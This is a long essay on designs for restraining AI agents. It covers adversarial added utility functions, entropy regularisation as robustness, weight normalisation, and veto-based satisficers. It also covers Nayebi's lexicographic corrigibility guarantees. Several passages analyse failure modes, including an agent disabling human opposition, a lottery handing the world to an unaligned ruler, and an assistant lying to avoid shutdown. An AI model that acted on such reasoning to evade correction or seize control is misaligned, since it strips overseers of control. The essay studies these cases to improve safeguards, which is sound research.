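Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, reached a related result. Many of their methods add a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when it chooses every action equally often. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) treated learning with this bonus as a game between the agent and an adversary who chooses the reward function. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who always chooses rock will lose to an opponent who notices.

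Eysenbach and Levine gave a more precise statement in a later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They proved that an agent's expected reward plus the entropy bonus equals its expected reward under the worst reward function in a certain set. The adversary knows the agent's policy before choosing the reward function, as C knows B's rule.

The set matters as much as the theorem. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out its exact limits for the KL penalty. The agent receives a reward, and the adversary subtracts an amount from it that can differ from act to act. Since u = v − w, the subtracted amount corresponds to w. In Armstrong's terms, the adversary must satisfy

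average of e^(βw) ≤ 1,

where the average is over ordinary behaviour and β controls the strictness of the limit. The best response is the optimiser that Cross and colleagues used in their junction example, with ordinary behaviour as the starting probabilities and β as the optimising power k.

For two acts worth 1.1 and 0.8, which are equally common in ordinary behaviour, the calculation with β = 1 is short:

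- The agent chooses the better act 57% of the time and the other 43% of the time.
- The worst adversary lowers the reward of the better act by 0.14 and raises that of the other by 0.16.
- Both acts are then worth 0.96, so the agent has nothing to gain by switching.

With β = 10 the adversary is weaker, and the agent chooses the better act 95% of the time.

This limit excludes every heavy-tailed w, because the average of e^(βw) is then infinite. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed errors. A developer who uses the penalty is in effect preparing for an adversary that can't use extreme values often enough to matter.

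The papers disagreed about what the entropy bonus achieves. Eysenbach and Levine wrote in 2021 that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on. This is because the bonus is never negative when the agent has a finite list of acts, so the reward plus the bonus is at least as high as the expected reward alone. It therefore can't be the worst case over a set that includes the original reward, unless the bonus is zero. Brekelmans and colleagues replaced the bonus with a KL penalty for departing from uniform behaviour. This changes the objective only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same, but the original reward now belongs to the set. A stronger penalty protects against a larger set.

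Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to a broad class of penalties and proved that the policy an agent learns under such a penalty is optimal for the worst-case reward. So a B of this kind is still a maximiser, but of the worst-case reward. In the two-act example, both acts are worth 0.96 under that reward, so a maximiser of it could just as well choose the first act every time. B keeps to the random mixture only while it continues to prepare for the adversary.

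Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots, with and without an entropy bonus, to push an object to a goal with no obstacles in the way. When they then added an obstacle, the robot trained with the bonus often avoided it because it had learned many routes, while the robot trained without the bonus almost always hit it. They found that this robustness appears only when the weight on entropy is fairly large. The experiment changed the surroundings and not the goal, so it is only indirect evidence about an added w.

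### What the intended goal leaves out

All these limits concern the difference between u and v, but the builders' description of u may be incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the example of a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal because the other two are hard to measure. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly.

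If no amount can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each of the four at 5. Maximising only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

An added function w could help here by giving some weight to diversity and well-being. If B maximises the sum, the total is 15.5 with a weight of 0.1 on each, 19.0 with a weight of 0.5 or 2, and 20 with the correct weight of 1. A rough w therefore recovers most of the loss even when its weights are wrong by a factor of two, as long as it includes the right things. This depends on the limit on attention being curved, so that each further unit of one thing requires giving up more of the others.

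C would choose the lowest weights the builders allow, including negative ones, so the candidate set needs a minimum weight for each omitted thing. The builders also have to know what they omitted. If neither u nor w includes well-being, v won't either, and a B that protects every component of v will still neglect well-being.

The paper offers two remedies for things left out of the goal. The robot could keep them all as they were at the start, so that any gain on the listed goal would be a real gain, but this is hard when the things are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, people could update the goal as the world changes, each time including whatever they then care about most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. In the paper's model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Armstrong's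 w is permanent, so his builders would have to make any such updates through u.

### A procedure for choosing the set

Builders could apply these results in the following order:

1. List everything people value that B's acts might affect, including what u omits, and require every w to give each omitted item at least a minimum positive weight.
2. Estimate the base distribution, meaning how often each kind of act occurs in ordinary behaviour.
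3. Choose one of the limits in the table below.
4. Take pairs of intended goals that B must treat differently, and check that no two functions in the set can make them look the same.
5. Solve a small version of the game by finding C's worst w for several designs of B. If the maximiser still wins, widen the set. If a B that ignores v wins, narrow it.

The table compares the limits, assuming A's score is the worst u consistent with v. The second column gives the most that v can overstate the value of an act that occurs once in 1,000 times in ordinary behaviour.

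| Limit on w | Largest overstatement | What A builds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size never above b | b | A maximiser | Up to 2b of u, with no restraint |
| Average of e^(βw) at most 1 | Just under 6.9/β | A B that chooses at random and favours high v | B often picks second-best acts |
| Average size at most m | 1,000m | A quantiliser | B rarely finds an exceptional act |
| None | Unlimited | A B that ignores v | All the information in v |

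The average limit comes closest to producing the B that Armstrong wanted, but it depends most on an accurate base distribution. If the builders think an act occurs once in a thousand times when it really occurs once in a million, v could overstate it to B by 1,000,000m instead of the 1,000m they expected. Under the exponential limit, the same mistake only raises the largest overstatement from 6.9/β to 13.8/β. Builders who can't estimate ordinary behaviour at all can use only the cap, which does not restrain B.

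## Setting the weight so the added function neither fades nor takes over

A limit on w, such as the cap b or the average size m, only restricts C if w and u are measured in the same units. Utility functions have no natural unit, though. As with the woman considering a check-up, doubling a function leaves the choices it leads to unchanged, but doubling only one of two functions changes their sum. The builders therefore have to choose a weight k for the added function, and the received goal becomes

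v = u + kw.

Suppose B runs a dam and picks one of five plans. The intended goal u is the electricity generated, in gigawatt-hours, and the added function w is the water left in the reservoir. Running the turbines at full power generates 20 gigawatt-hours and leaves 200,000 cubic metres of water. Turning them off generates nothing and leaves a million. If the builders set k to 1 and measure water in thousands of cubic metres, full power scores 220 and turning the turbines off scores 1,000, so B generates nothing. If they measure it in millions, the scores are 20.2 and 1, and B generates as much as it can.

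### Three rules that disagree

One way to set the weight k is to give both functions an equal range, so the gap between the best and worst option is the same for each. Another is to give them equal variance, so their scores are equally spread around their averages. The Nash bargaining solution, which economists use to predict or recommend a deal between two parties, doesn't need k. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal, and picks the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over that point.

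The table counts water in thousands of cubic metres and sets both disagreement values at zero, the lowest score on each function.

| Plan | Electricity (u) | Water (w) | Equal range (k = 0.02) | Equal variance (k = 0.0268) | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 20 | 200 | 24.0 | 25.4 | 4,000 |
| Reduced power | 13 | 500 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 6,500 |
| Turbines off | 0 | 1,000 | 20.0 | 26.8 | 0 |
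| Full power, gates open | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Turbines off, gates open | 0 | 400 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 0 |

If u and w are scaled to have equal range, B chooses full power. If they are scaled to have equal variance, it chooses no power, and under the Nash solution it chooses reduced power. A weighted sum gives the reduced-power plan only if k is between 0.0233 and 0.026. Below 0.0233, w only breaks the tie between the two full-power plans, and above 0.026, B abandons u completely.

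### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend equal variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write about people who are unsure which moral theory is right, so their arguments apply to Armstrong's sum only by analogy. They want two theories that a person considers equally likely to have equal influence on what the person does.

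A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on any choice. In the argument for equal variance, a theory's influence is therefore its distance from the nearest such theory. If this is ordinary geometric distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so equal influence requires equal variance. Ordinary distance is not obviously the right measure, though, and using the largest single difference would support equal range instead.

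Their main objection to equal range is that it gives too much power to any function that rates nearly all options either very good or very bad. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal range makes one lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, and the same would be true if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%. Equal variance gives functions like the absolutist theory's less weight and favours functions whose extreme scores are rare.

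C could exploit either rule. With a fixed range, it would choose a w that scores every act at the top or the bottom. With a fixed variance, it would concentrate w on a rare act. If that act occurs once in 1,000 times in ordinary behaviour, it could score about 32 standard deviations above the average. A cap of similar size would allow far less, while a limit on the average size would allow far more, 1,000m.

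Armstrong worked on the problem with the three philosophers but was less convinced than they were. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he called equal range the dumbest of the methods but found it had the best formal properties. One of his tests was to list the same option twice, which should make no difference. At the dam, listing "turbines off" twice lowers the equal-variance weight to 0.0243, and B switches to reduced power. Deleting the last plan in the table, which no sensible operator would choose, lowers the weight to 0.0217, and B switches to full power.

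Under equal range, adding duplicate plans doesn't change the weight, but deleting a plan can. Without the plan that drains the reservoir, the range of w shrinks to 800, k rises to 0.025, and B again chooses reduced power. Armstrong noted that no method is immune to such changes unless it lets one function dictate the choice. The same is true of lying, where reporting a false utility function leads to a choice that scores higher on the true one.

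### Measuring the spread once

Some of this instability disappears if the builders measure the spread of u and w over a fixed reference set instead of the options B happens to have. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend using all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely each was to begin with. Normalising within each decision separately can lead an agent to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. It also makes every decision equally important to both functions, even though some may matter far more to one than to the other.

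Recalculating the weight as circumstances change can drive w to zero. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested setting weights so that a dollar has the same value under every theory, then noticed a problem with theories that have diminishing returns. The less money such a theory receives, the more another dollar is worth under it, so the rule lowers the theory's weight. This lowers its funding again, and the cycle repeats until the theory receives nothing.

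Engineers who train language models on several rewards at once face the dam operator's problem with units. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward between 0 and 1 with another whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the two before normalising, the second reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell, so they normalise each reward separately first. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that the spread of each reward fluctuates sharply early in training because the model itself is changing. Its developers therefore measure the mean and standard deviation on the starting model and keep those figures fixed. Neither project involved an adversary or a hidden goal.

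Fixing k also has a drawback, because the two functions may no longer be on comparable scales once B behaves very differently from the reference set, and nothing in v will correct this.

### What bargaining adds

The Nash solution avoids the problem of units, because measuring water in litres would multiply every product in the table by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to a person's conflicting moral theories. They point out that it needs a disagreement point, and that moral theories have no obvious one because they bargain only metaphorically. Candidates include the worst available score for each theory, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and doing nothing.

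The choice of no-deal outcome matters as much as k did. Suppose that without a deal the dam would generate 10 gigawatt-hours and empty the reservoir. The gains from full power are then 10 and 200, with a product of 2,000, while the gains from reduced power are 3 and 500, with a product of 1,500. If B has to choose one plan outright, it now chooses full power.

Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms, so the Nash solution tends to avoid extremes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor choosing how to spend a fixed budget on relieving poverty and helping animals. If the value of each cause rises linearly with spending, a weighted sum gives everything to one cause, but the Nash solution divides the money. They don't see this as much of an advantage, because a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause is equally good by the Nash criterion.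 Armstrong's builders would face the same problem, since a B that tosses a coin between two extremes is not restrained.

Another of their examples involves two decisions, each of which matters greatly under a different moral theory and little under the other. If the agent treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, and the average result is 0 for both theories. If the agent treats them as one decision, it follows each theory where that theory's stakes are highest, and the result is 9 for both. The outcome therefore depends on how the agent's choices are divided up. A weighted sum doesn't have this defect when the decisions are independent.

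*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system for ranking lists of items that uses a practical method related to the Nash product. The system rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 within a group of candidate lists and takes a weighted geometric mean, so a high score on one objective can't make up for a very low score on another. A small minimum score prevents a single zero from making the whole mean zero. With equal weights, this rule would pick reduced power for the dam.

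### How large w should be

Armstrong's builders don't believe in w, so they have no duty to give it equal weight, but they do need to hide which part of v is u. If the spread of w were always a hundredth of the spread of u, A could tell B to follow the large differences in v and ignore the small ones, and w would no longer give A a reason for restraint. Builders should therefore normalise w in the same way as the goals that u might be. The two-job game does this by drawing both numbers from 1.0 and 1.2.

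If w stays between −b and b, a maximiser loses at most 2kb of u, so builders who can accept a loss of L should keep the weight k at or below L/(2b). A weight that meets this limit at the start can still fail later.

### Fading when resources grow

Suppose B divides R units of some resource, using x for u and y for w, and that u = x while w is the natural logarithm of y. Then B maximises

v = (R − y) + k log y.

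One more unit for w adds about k/y and subtracts 1, so B stops when y equals k. With k = 10, w gets 10 units whatever R is. That is 10% of R when R is 100 but only 0.1% when R is 10,000. So when R is large, w has no noticeable influence on how B uses its resources, even though the formula hasn't changed.

The outcome depends on how the two functions taper.

| u | w | k | w's share of 100 units | w's share of 10,000 units |
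|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | log y | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| x | y | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| x | y | 1.1 | 100% | 100% |
| log x | log y | 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| log x | y | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |

In the last row, u fades because only u has diminishing returns. When both functions are linear, as in the original two-job game, raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 takes w from no influence to total control. The shares are stable only when both functions are logarithmic, in which case w always receives k/(1 + k) of the total.

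A commenter on Armstrong's post about the robot and the squares worried that functions whose returns diminish slowly would dominate any average of candidate goals. Armstrong replied that one should renormalise the functions. This helps less than he implied, because it only slows the fading and requires somebody to keep changing a function that he wanted to be permanent. In the first row, suppose the builders set k by equal range, with y running from 1 to R. With 100 units, k is 21.5 and w gets 21.5% of the resource. If they recalculate k for 10,000 units, it rises to 1,086 and w gets 10.9%. If they keep the original k, w gets 0.2%.

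Builders could instead make the shares stable by giving B the logarithms of both functions, but this would make B more averse to risk. If u is really linear, an even chance of 1 or 90 units, which averages 45.5, is worth much more than 10 units for certain. B would still choose the certain 10 if it maximised log u.

As B becomes more powerful, A also has less motive to restrain it. In the earlier example with 1,000 acts, A built a quantiliser that picked from the top 14%. If B's options become a hundred times as valuable and w stays the same, the best quantiliser picks from the top 1.4%. If w also grows a hundredfold, the best share stays at 14%. How strongly A restrains B depends on the ratio between the two functions, so the builders need to know roughly how powerful B will become before they choose k.

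### Fading over time

Many agents discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Suppose B multiplies the value of u by 0.99 for each step of delay and the value of w by 0.90. After t steps, the weight of w relative to u has fallen to (0.90/0.99)^t of its initial value, which is 39% after 10 steps and 0.85% after 50. B's plans for the distant future would therefore serve u almost exclusively, or w if the two factors were swapped.

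It is less clear whether B will follow such a plan. Suppose that at step 50 it must choose between 1 point of u and 10 points of w, with k = 1. At step 0, B values the point of u at 0.61 and the 10 points of w at 0.05 in total, so it plans to take the point of u. If B restarts its discounting at each step, then at step 50 it values them at 1 and 10, and takes the points of w.

Economists know this problem from attempts to combine the preferences of people with different discount rates. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) discusses a theorem that applies when people share one stream of consumption and their weights are constant. Under those conditions, collective preferences that never pass up an improvement for everybody must either change over time or match one person's preferences. One remedy uses the weighted average of the discount factors for everyone. With equal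 weights, u and w would both get 0.945, and w would no longer fade. But a unit of u at step 50 would then count for only 6% as much as a unit now, instead of 61%, so B would neglect the long term for both functions. Armstrong's builders can do better, because they write w themselves and can give it the same discount factor as u.

B could instead keep its original schedule and never restart the discounting. It must then remember how many steps have passed, since the same situation calls for different choices at step 5 and step 50. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes the general point that combining such objectives consistently requires a reward that depends on the history and not only on the present state. The paper also describes a drawback of consistency, that preferences at the first moment become decisive for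 all time. It treats this as a strong case against requiring consistency over a long horizon, because later generations shouldn't be bound by their ancestors' preferences. Builders who want w to be permanent want this binding, but they need a first-moment schedule that doesn't reduce w to 0.85% of its weight.

### When two sets of beliefs are involved

An agent's observations can also shift the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties with different goals and beliefs who jointly build a machine to act for them. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

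His theorem gives the machine's weight on each party at any step:

current weight = starting weight × probability that the party's beliefs gave to the observations so far.

The machine also has to use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an act would serve that party. So the weight moves towards whichever party predicts better.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot with fixed weights can't offer it, because it would give Alice's and Bob's utilities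 the same weights whichever colour it saw.

Small differences in prediction compound quickly. Suppose two parties start with equal weight, and at each step the first party's beliefs give the actual observation a probability of 0.4 while the second party's give it 0.6. The ratio of the first party's weight to the second's is then multiplied by 2/3 at each step, falling to about 13% after five steps and 1.7% after ten. By then the machine has almost stopped acting on the first party's goal, even though that party cares about it as much as before.

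The weights don't shift in Armstrong's scheme as he described it, because B uses one set of beliefs to evaluate the whole of v. Critch shows that when the parties have the same beliefs, the machine maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights. This is an older result of the economist Harsanyi.

The theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) also requires that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, that they settle the policy in advance, and that the machine act for a limited number of steps. It doesn't cover parties who keep some control over the machine afterwards, as builders usually would. Critch adds that a party might gain by lying about its beliefs, and that his model assumes a clear line between the machine and its environment. The theorem also doesn't predict what a given machine will do. Builders can insist on fixed weights if they accept that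 both parties could have expected more from a bet on their differing beliefs. Pareto optimality doesn't protect w, because a machine that ignores one party completely can also be Pareto optimal.

The result would matter if w came from a second AI with its own model of the world, and the builders combined the two by looking for a policy that both models favoured. Whoever supplied w could then increase its weight just by supplying a model that predicts well. If the second AI predicted badly, it would lose its influence over B, even if its goal was what kept B out of trouble.

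The same arithmetic can apply with a single set of beliefs. Critch notes that his weights can be read as probabilities that each goal is the right one, though he finds this reading a little unnatural. Under the rule that has B investigate which part of v is u, the weights would literally be such probabilities. B would shift effort towards one part after each observation that is more likely if that part is u than if the other is. Ten observations that favour the other part over w by 0.6 to 0.4 would leave w with the same 1.7%.

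### Checking a proposed weight

Builders need two numbers before they can check a value of k: the smallest relative weight or share at which w still restrains B, and the largest loss of u that they can accept. They can then run the following checks:

1. **More resources.** Solve the problem again with 10, 100 and 10,000 times the resources that B has now, and record how much goes to u and to w each time.
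2. **A longer horizon.** Calculate the relative weight of w at the last step that B will plan for, and then let B re-plan from a later step to see whether it keeps to its original choice.
3. **New information.** Add and remove options, list some of them twice, and give B evidence about which part of v is u. The value of k and the relative weight of w should both stay the same.

The table applies a minimum of 10% for w to the examples above.

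| Check | Example | w stays at 10% or more until | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| More resources | u = x, w = log y, k = 10 | B has 100 units | Give u and w returns of the same shape |
| A longer horizon | w discounted at 0.90, u at 0.99 | Step 24 | Use one discount factor |
| New information | Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 | The fifth observation | Use one set of beliefs, and don't let B update the weights |

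The builders should also run each check with the roles of u and w reversed, because whatever makes w fade in one example makes it take over in the other. Finally, they should compare B's choices with and without w. At the dam, w remains in the formula whether k is 0.01 or 0.02, but in both cases B runs the turbines at full power, as it could have done with u alone.

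## Using a veto or a strict priority instead of a sum

In a sum of two utility functions, the weight determines how much a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Two other designs limit this tradeoff. One gives a second AI a veto over what the first AI builds. The other ranks the goals, so the agent uses a lower goal only to choose between options that are equally good on the higher ones.

### A satisficer that another AI can veto

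Armstrong proposed the veto in *Creating a satisficer* (2015), a month after his post on the added function. He wanted an agent that would pursue a goal u without giving much help to a u-maximiser or much resistance to a u-minimiser.

The design uses a second function, z. (Armstrong's letter for it was v, which in his earlier scheme stands for the received goal.) It has three steps:

1. A designer that wants u − z to be as high as possible creates a satisficer, S. The designer knows neither u nor z, and creating S is the only thing it can do.
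2. A verifier that wants εu + z to be as high as possible reads the designer's reasoning and accepts or vetoes S. Since ε is a small positive number, the verifier cares almost entirely about z.
3. If the verifier accepts, the builders give S the goal u, and S acts in the world.

B receives w as part of its goal, but S never receives z. The second function can therefore affect S only through how the designer builds S.

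Armstrong also required u to have an upper limit that is easy to approach. In the comments, he gave the example of a goal that scores 1 if an AI makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, for an AI that can easily make ten. Even this goal is unsafe for a maximiser, which could keep using resources to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

### Why S should leave z alone

Let Δu and Δz be the changes in the expected values of u and z if the builders make S. The designer gains only if Δu − Δz is above zero, and the verifier accepts only if εΔu + Δz is at least zero. Both conditions hold when

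−εΔu ≤ Δz < Δu.

If Δu is 1 and ε is 0.01, S can lower z by at most 0.01. It could raise z by almost 1, but the designer wants z to be low and has no reason to allow that.

The designer can't make S push z down by exactly 0.01, because it doesn't know what z is. Suppose z is equally likely to be some quantity q or its negative, −q. Armstrong said he would generally choose candidates in such pairs. If S raises q by 0.3 and z is −q, the verifier vetoes S. If z is q, the verifier accepts S, but z rises by 0.3 and the designer gains only 0.7. The designer's average gain is 0.35, compared with 1 for an S that achieves the same u and leaves q unchanged. Lowering q by 0.3 gives the same average. With many candidate pairs, the designer does best by building an S that leaves nearly all of them unchanged.

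Armstrong expected this to limit S's impact in general, because the verifier reasons as if somebody will later release it to pursue z. An S that used up a large share of the world's resources would leave less for the verifier, so the verifier would veto it. An S that killed or disabled the people who might resist the verifier would make z easier to raise, so the designer wouldn't build it. Armstrong also suggested that the designer use something like a soft minimum over the possible z's instead of an average, so that small gains on many of them could not offset a large loss on one.

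The limit on u matters here too, because if S could raise u by 1,000, the verifier would accept a loss of 10 on z. Armstrong told a reader that the designer might then be tempted to build a u-maximiser and count on the verifier to accept it.

The design blocks good side effects along with bad ones. If z could be Bob's happiness or its negative, S can't do much for Bob, because a verifier maximizing the negative would veto it. Armstrong accepted this because he thought an arbitrary z was more likely to be nasty than nice. When the reader who raised the case of Bob complained that the scheme seemed to extract useful work from ignorance, Armstrong replied that this was his aim.

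### Taylor's objections

Jessica Taylor questioned whether an S that left every candidate z unchanged would be safe. If no candidate is close to human values, S could destroy what people value without changing any candidate. Armstrong answered that destroying human values on a large scale means destroying or neutralising humans, which is hard to do without making some verifier's later task easier or harder.

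Taylor then supposed that the candidates describe the world without reference to minds. S could lobotomise everyone, and no candidate would reflect the difference. Armstrong replied that lobotomised people resist less, so a verifier would find z easier to maximise and the designer would object. The design would not need a definition of lobotomy, because the loss of human resistance would count as a large impact. Taylor said this made sense, and that she had assumed the verifier could only veto.

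Her last objection was a lottery over future rulers. Suppose there are 500 candidate pairs, and each quantity has an expected value of 0 if nobody builds S. An S could pick one of the 500 at random, toss a coin to choose between its quantity and the negative of that quantity, and hand the world to an AI that maximises the chosen one plus a small multiple of u. Every quantity would still have an expected value of 0, and u would be near its limit, but the world would certainly be ruled by an AI whose goal was very probably far from human values.

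Her comment was the last in the exchange. The lottery seems to fail against the verifier Armstrong specified, which is certain that it will later be released. That verifier expects a high z if nobody builds S, and it would lose most of that z under a lottery that hands the world to somebody else. But the release it is certain of will not happen. If it gave its release only a small probability, the lottery could compensate it by giving its goal the same chance of winning.

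Taylor tentatively concluded that the builders should draw the candidates from the values that a future ruler might have, and trust that human values are probable enough among them. Armstrong wanted the design to work without a list that included human values. In *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*, he notes that a collection made up mostly of tiny variations on one function is essentially the same as that function alone, a warning that applies to any such list. He suggested giving simpler functions more probability.

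### Two vetoes or one

Taylor also proposed a simpler arrangement in which the designer knows u and wants only u. The builders then pick z at random and give a veto to a verifier that wants εu + z, to one that wants εu − z, or to both. Adding a large penalty for a veto might remove the need for a u whose limit is easy to approach. Armstrong preferred that the designer not know u, so that a single design would work for many goals.

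He also thought that two opposed vetoes were similar to one veto by a resource-gathering agent. Such an agent puts equal odds on its goal being z or −z, so it seeks power until it learns which, like the agent with the paperclip buttons. Taylor showed that they differ. If S raises z by 1 and does nothing else, the verifier that wants −z loses 1 and vetoes the action. The resource gatherer's expected change is ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0, so it doesn't object. Two opposed vetoes block changes to z in either direction, while the resource gatherer vetoes only actions that reduce its own future power.

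If the two verifiers expect release, neither would veto an S that disabled all human opposition, because that would make their later task easier. In Armstrong's version, the designer prevents this because it wants z to be low, but Taylor's designer is indifferent to z.

Armstrong later noted in his index of ideas that he had "big doubts" about the satisficer approach, but he gave no reasons there.

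### Ranking the goals

In a strict priority, or lexicographic order, a lower-ranked goal matters only when the options tie on every higher-ranked goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this ordering to keep an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's design has no hidden function or adversary, so it is relevant to Armstrong's scheme only by analogy.

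The model is a one-round game between a human and an AI assistant. The assistant can propose an act and wait for the human's approval, act at once and disable the off switch, or shut itself down. It can also send the human a message. The result's score has five terms. The last column gives one set of weights that meets Nayebi's conditions when the task score stays between −1 and 1 and any impact penalty above zero is at least 0.5.

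| Term | What it scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting for approval gets 1, anything else gets −1 | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| U₂, switch access | Penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| U₄, low impact | Penalty for the average change in a list of other functions, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 | 5 |
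| U₅, task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B | 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted total, so this is formally still a sum. The priority comes from the gaps between the weights. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights in order and c is the smallest impact penalty above zero, the conditions are

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

One condition makes the worst total from waiting higher than the best total from not waiting. An assistant that waits, lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at its task gets 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. One that acts without approval, tells the truth, has no impact and succeeds gets −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. No task reward can therefore make up for disobedience. The other two conditions do the same for lying and for impact.

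This is possible only because the task score has a limit. If U₅ could grow without end, it would eventually outweigh the penalties, whatever their fixed weights, just as u outgrew w in the resource examples. If c, the smallest penalty, were 0.01 instead of 0.5, α₄ would have to exceed 200, and the weights above it would have to rise too. The Nayebi version published in February 2026 suggests rounding penalties up to multiples of a fixed step, so that c can't be tiny.

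### What Nayebi proves

Under these conditions, every optimal policy in the one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact. Within those limits it pursues the task. The result holds for any pattern of information and doesn't require the human to be rational.

An assistant can satisfy all of this and still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the act is worth −2 to people, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits for approval and then does the harmful act. To guarantee that people do not end up worse off, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever the act is expected to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is worth at least 0 on average.

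Nayebi also proves that no single reward, added up over time with discounting, can meet every requirement of corrigibility in all environments where the agent can shut down, replace its reward with a higher constant, and reach catastrophic states that its reward rates as good. The five-term total is also a single number, so the theorem would apply to it if the assistant could overwrite that total. Nayebi therefore hard-codes the terms and counts any change to them or their weights as impact.

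A trained assistant would learn its terms imperfectly. Nayebi shows that in one round the chance of failure is at most C(e + 4m), where e is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, m is the largest error in the learned total, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights in the table, C is 3.2. If e and m are both 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 16%. If both are 0.1, the formula gives 160%, so it provides no guarantee.

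The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible situation. Developers can measure average error on test data, but they can't easily rule out a large error in some rare case, which a strong optimiser might seek out.

### When the game has many rounds

The guarantee for repeated rounds is much weaker. Its proof requires each gap between the weights to be larger than the most that all later rounds together could contribute. With a discount factor of γ per round, that amount is 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the largest possible total for a round, ignoring signs.

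The gap that protects low impact is at most α₄, while the ordering of the weights and the condition on α₁ make S larger than 4.5α₄. The proof therefore works only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/9, which means γ must be below 0.1, so a reward one round later must count for less than a tenth as much. In an appendix, Nayebi puts the limit at one third at best, but that figure leaves out the rise in the other weights that a larger α₄ requires. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping every round in the same way can't help once γ reaches one half, because the later rounds could then contribute as much as the largest difference that one round can produce.

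Without the limit on γ, the assistant could gain by telling a lie to prevent a shutdown, even though truthfulness ranks far above the task. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward for waiting ends when the human switches the assistant off. With the weights in the table, the assistant would lose up to 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90 points of future deference reward if it were shut down, but only 12 points for one lie.

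Other parts of the theorem also promise little over long periods:

- **Failure.** The bound on the chance of failure includes a factor that adds up 1/γ raised to the number of each round. If γ is 0.05, that factor is 168,421 after five rounds, so the errors would have to be minute.
- **Loss of control.** A meter from 0 to 1 tracks how much control people have lost. Over ten rounds without a failure, the theorem says that the chance of the meter passing 0.5 is at most 98.8%.
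- **Benefit.** The guarantee that people benefit requires the lowest expected task score in any round to be at least B. Since B is also the highest possible score, the assistant would have to do perfectly every time, and the formula then allows no error at all.

A commenter on Nayebi's forum summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, raised a more general problem with strict priority. Lower goals then matter only when options tie exactly on the top goal. When an agent is uncertain about the world, almost any choice has some small expected effect on the top goal, so exact ties disappear and the agent in practice ignores its lower goals.

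Nayebi replied that the four safety terms test only a single step. Waiting scores exactly 1 whatever happens afterwards, so many options tie and the AI can choose between them based on the task. The commenter agreed that the formalism achieves this and thought the hard part was building an AI that is short-sighted in the right way. In the case of the lie, the assistant goes wrong because it adds up safety scores over future rounds. If it judged the safety terms on the current round alone, it would gain nothing by lying.

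### What nobody can check

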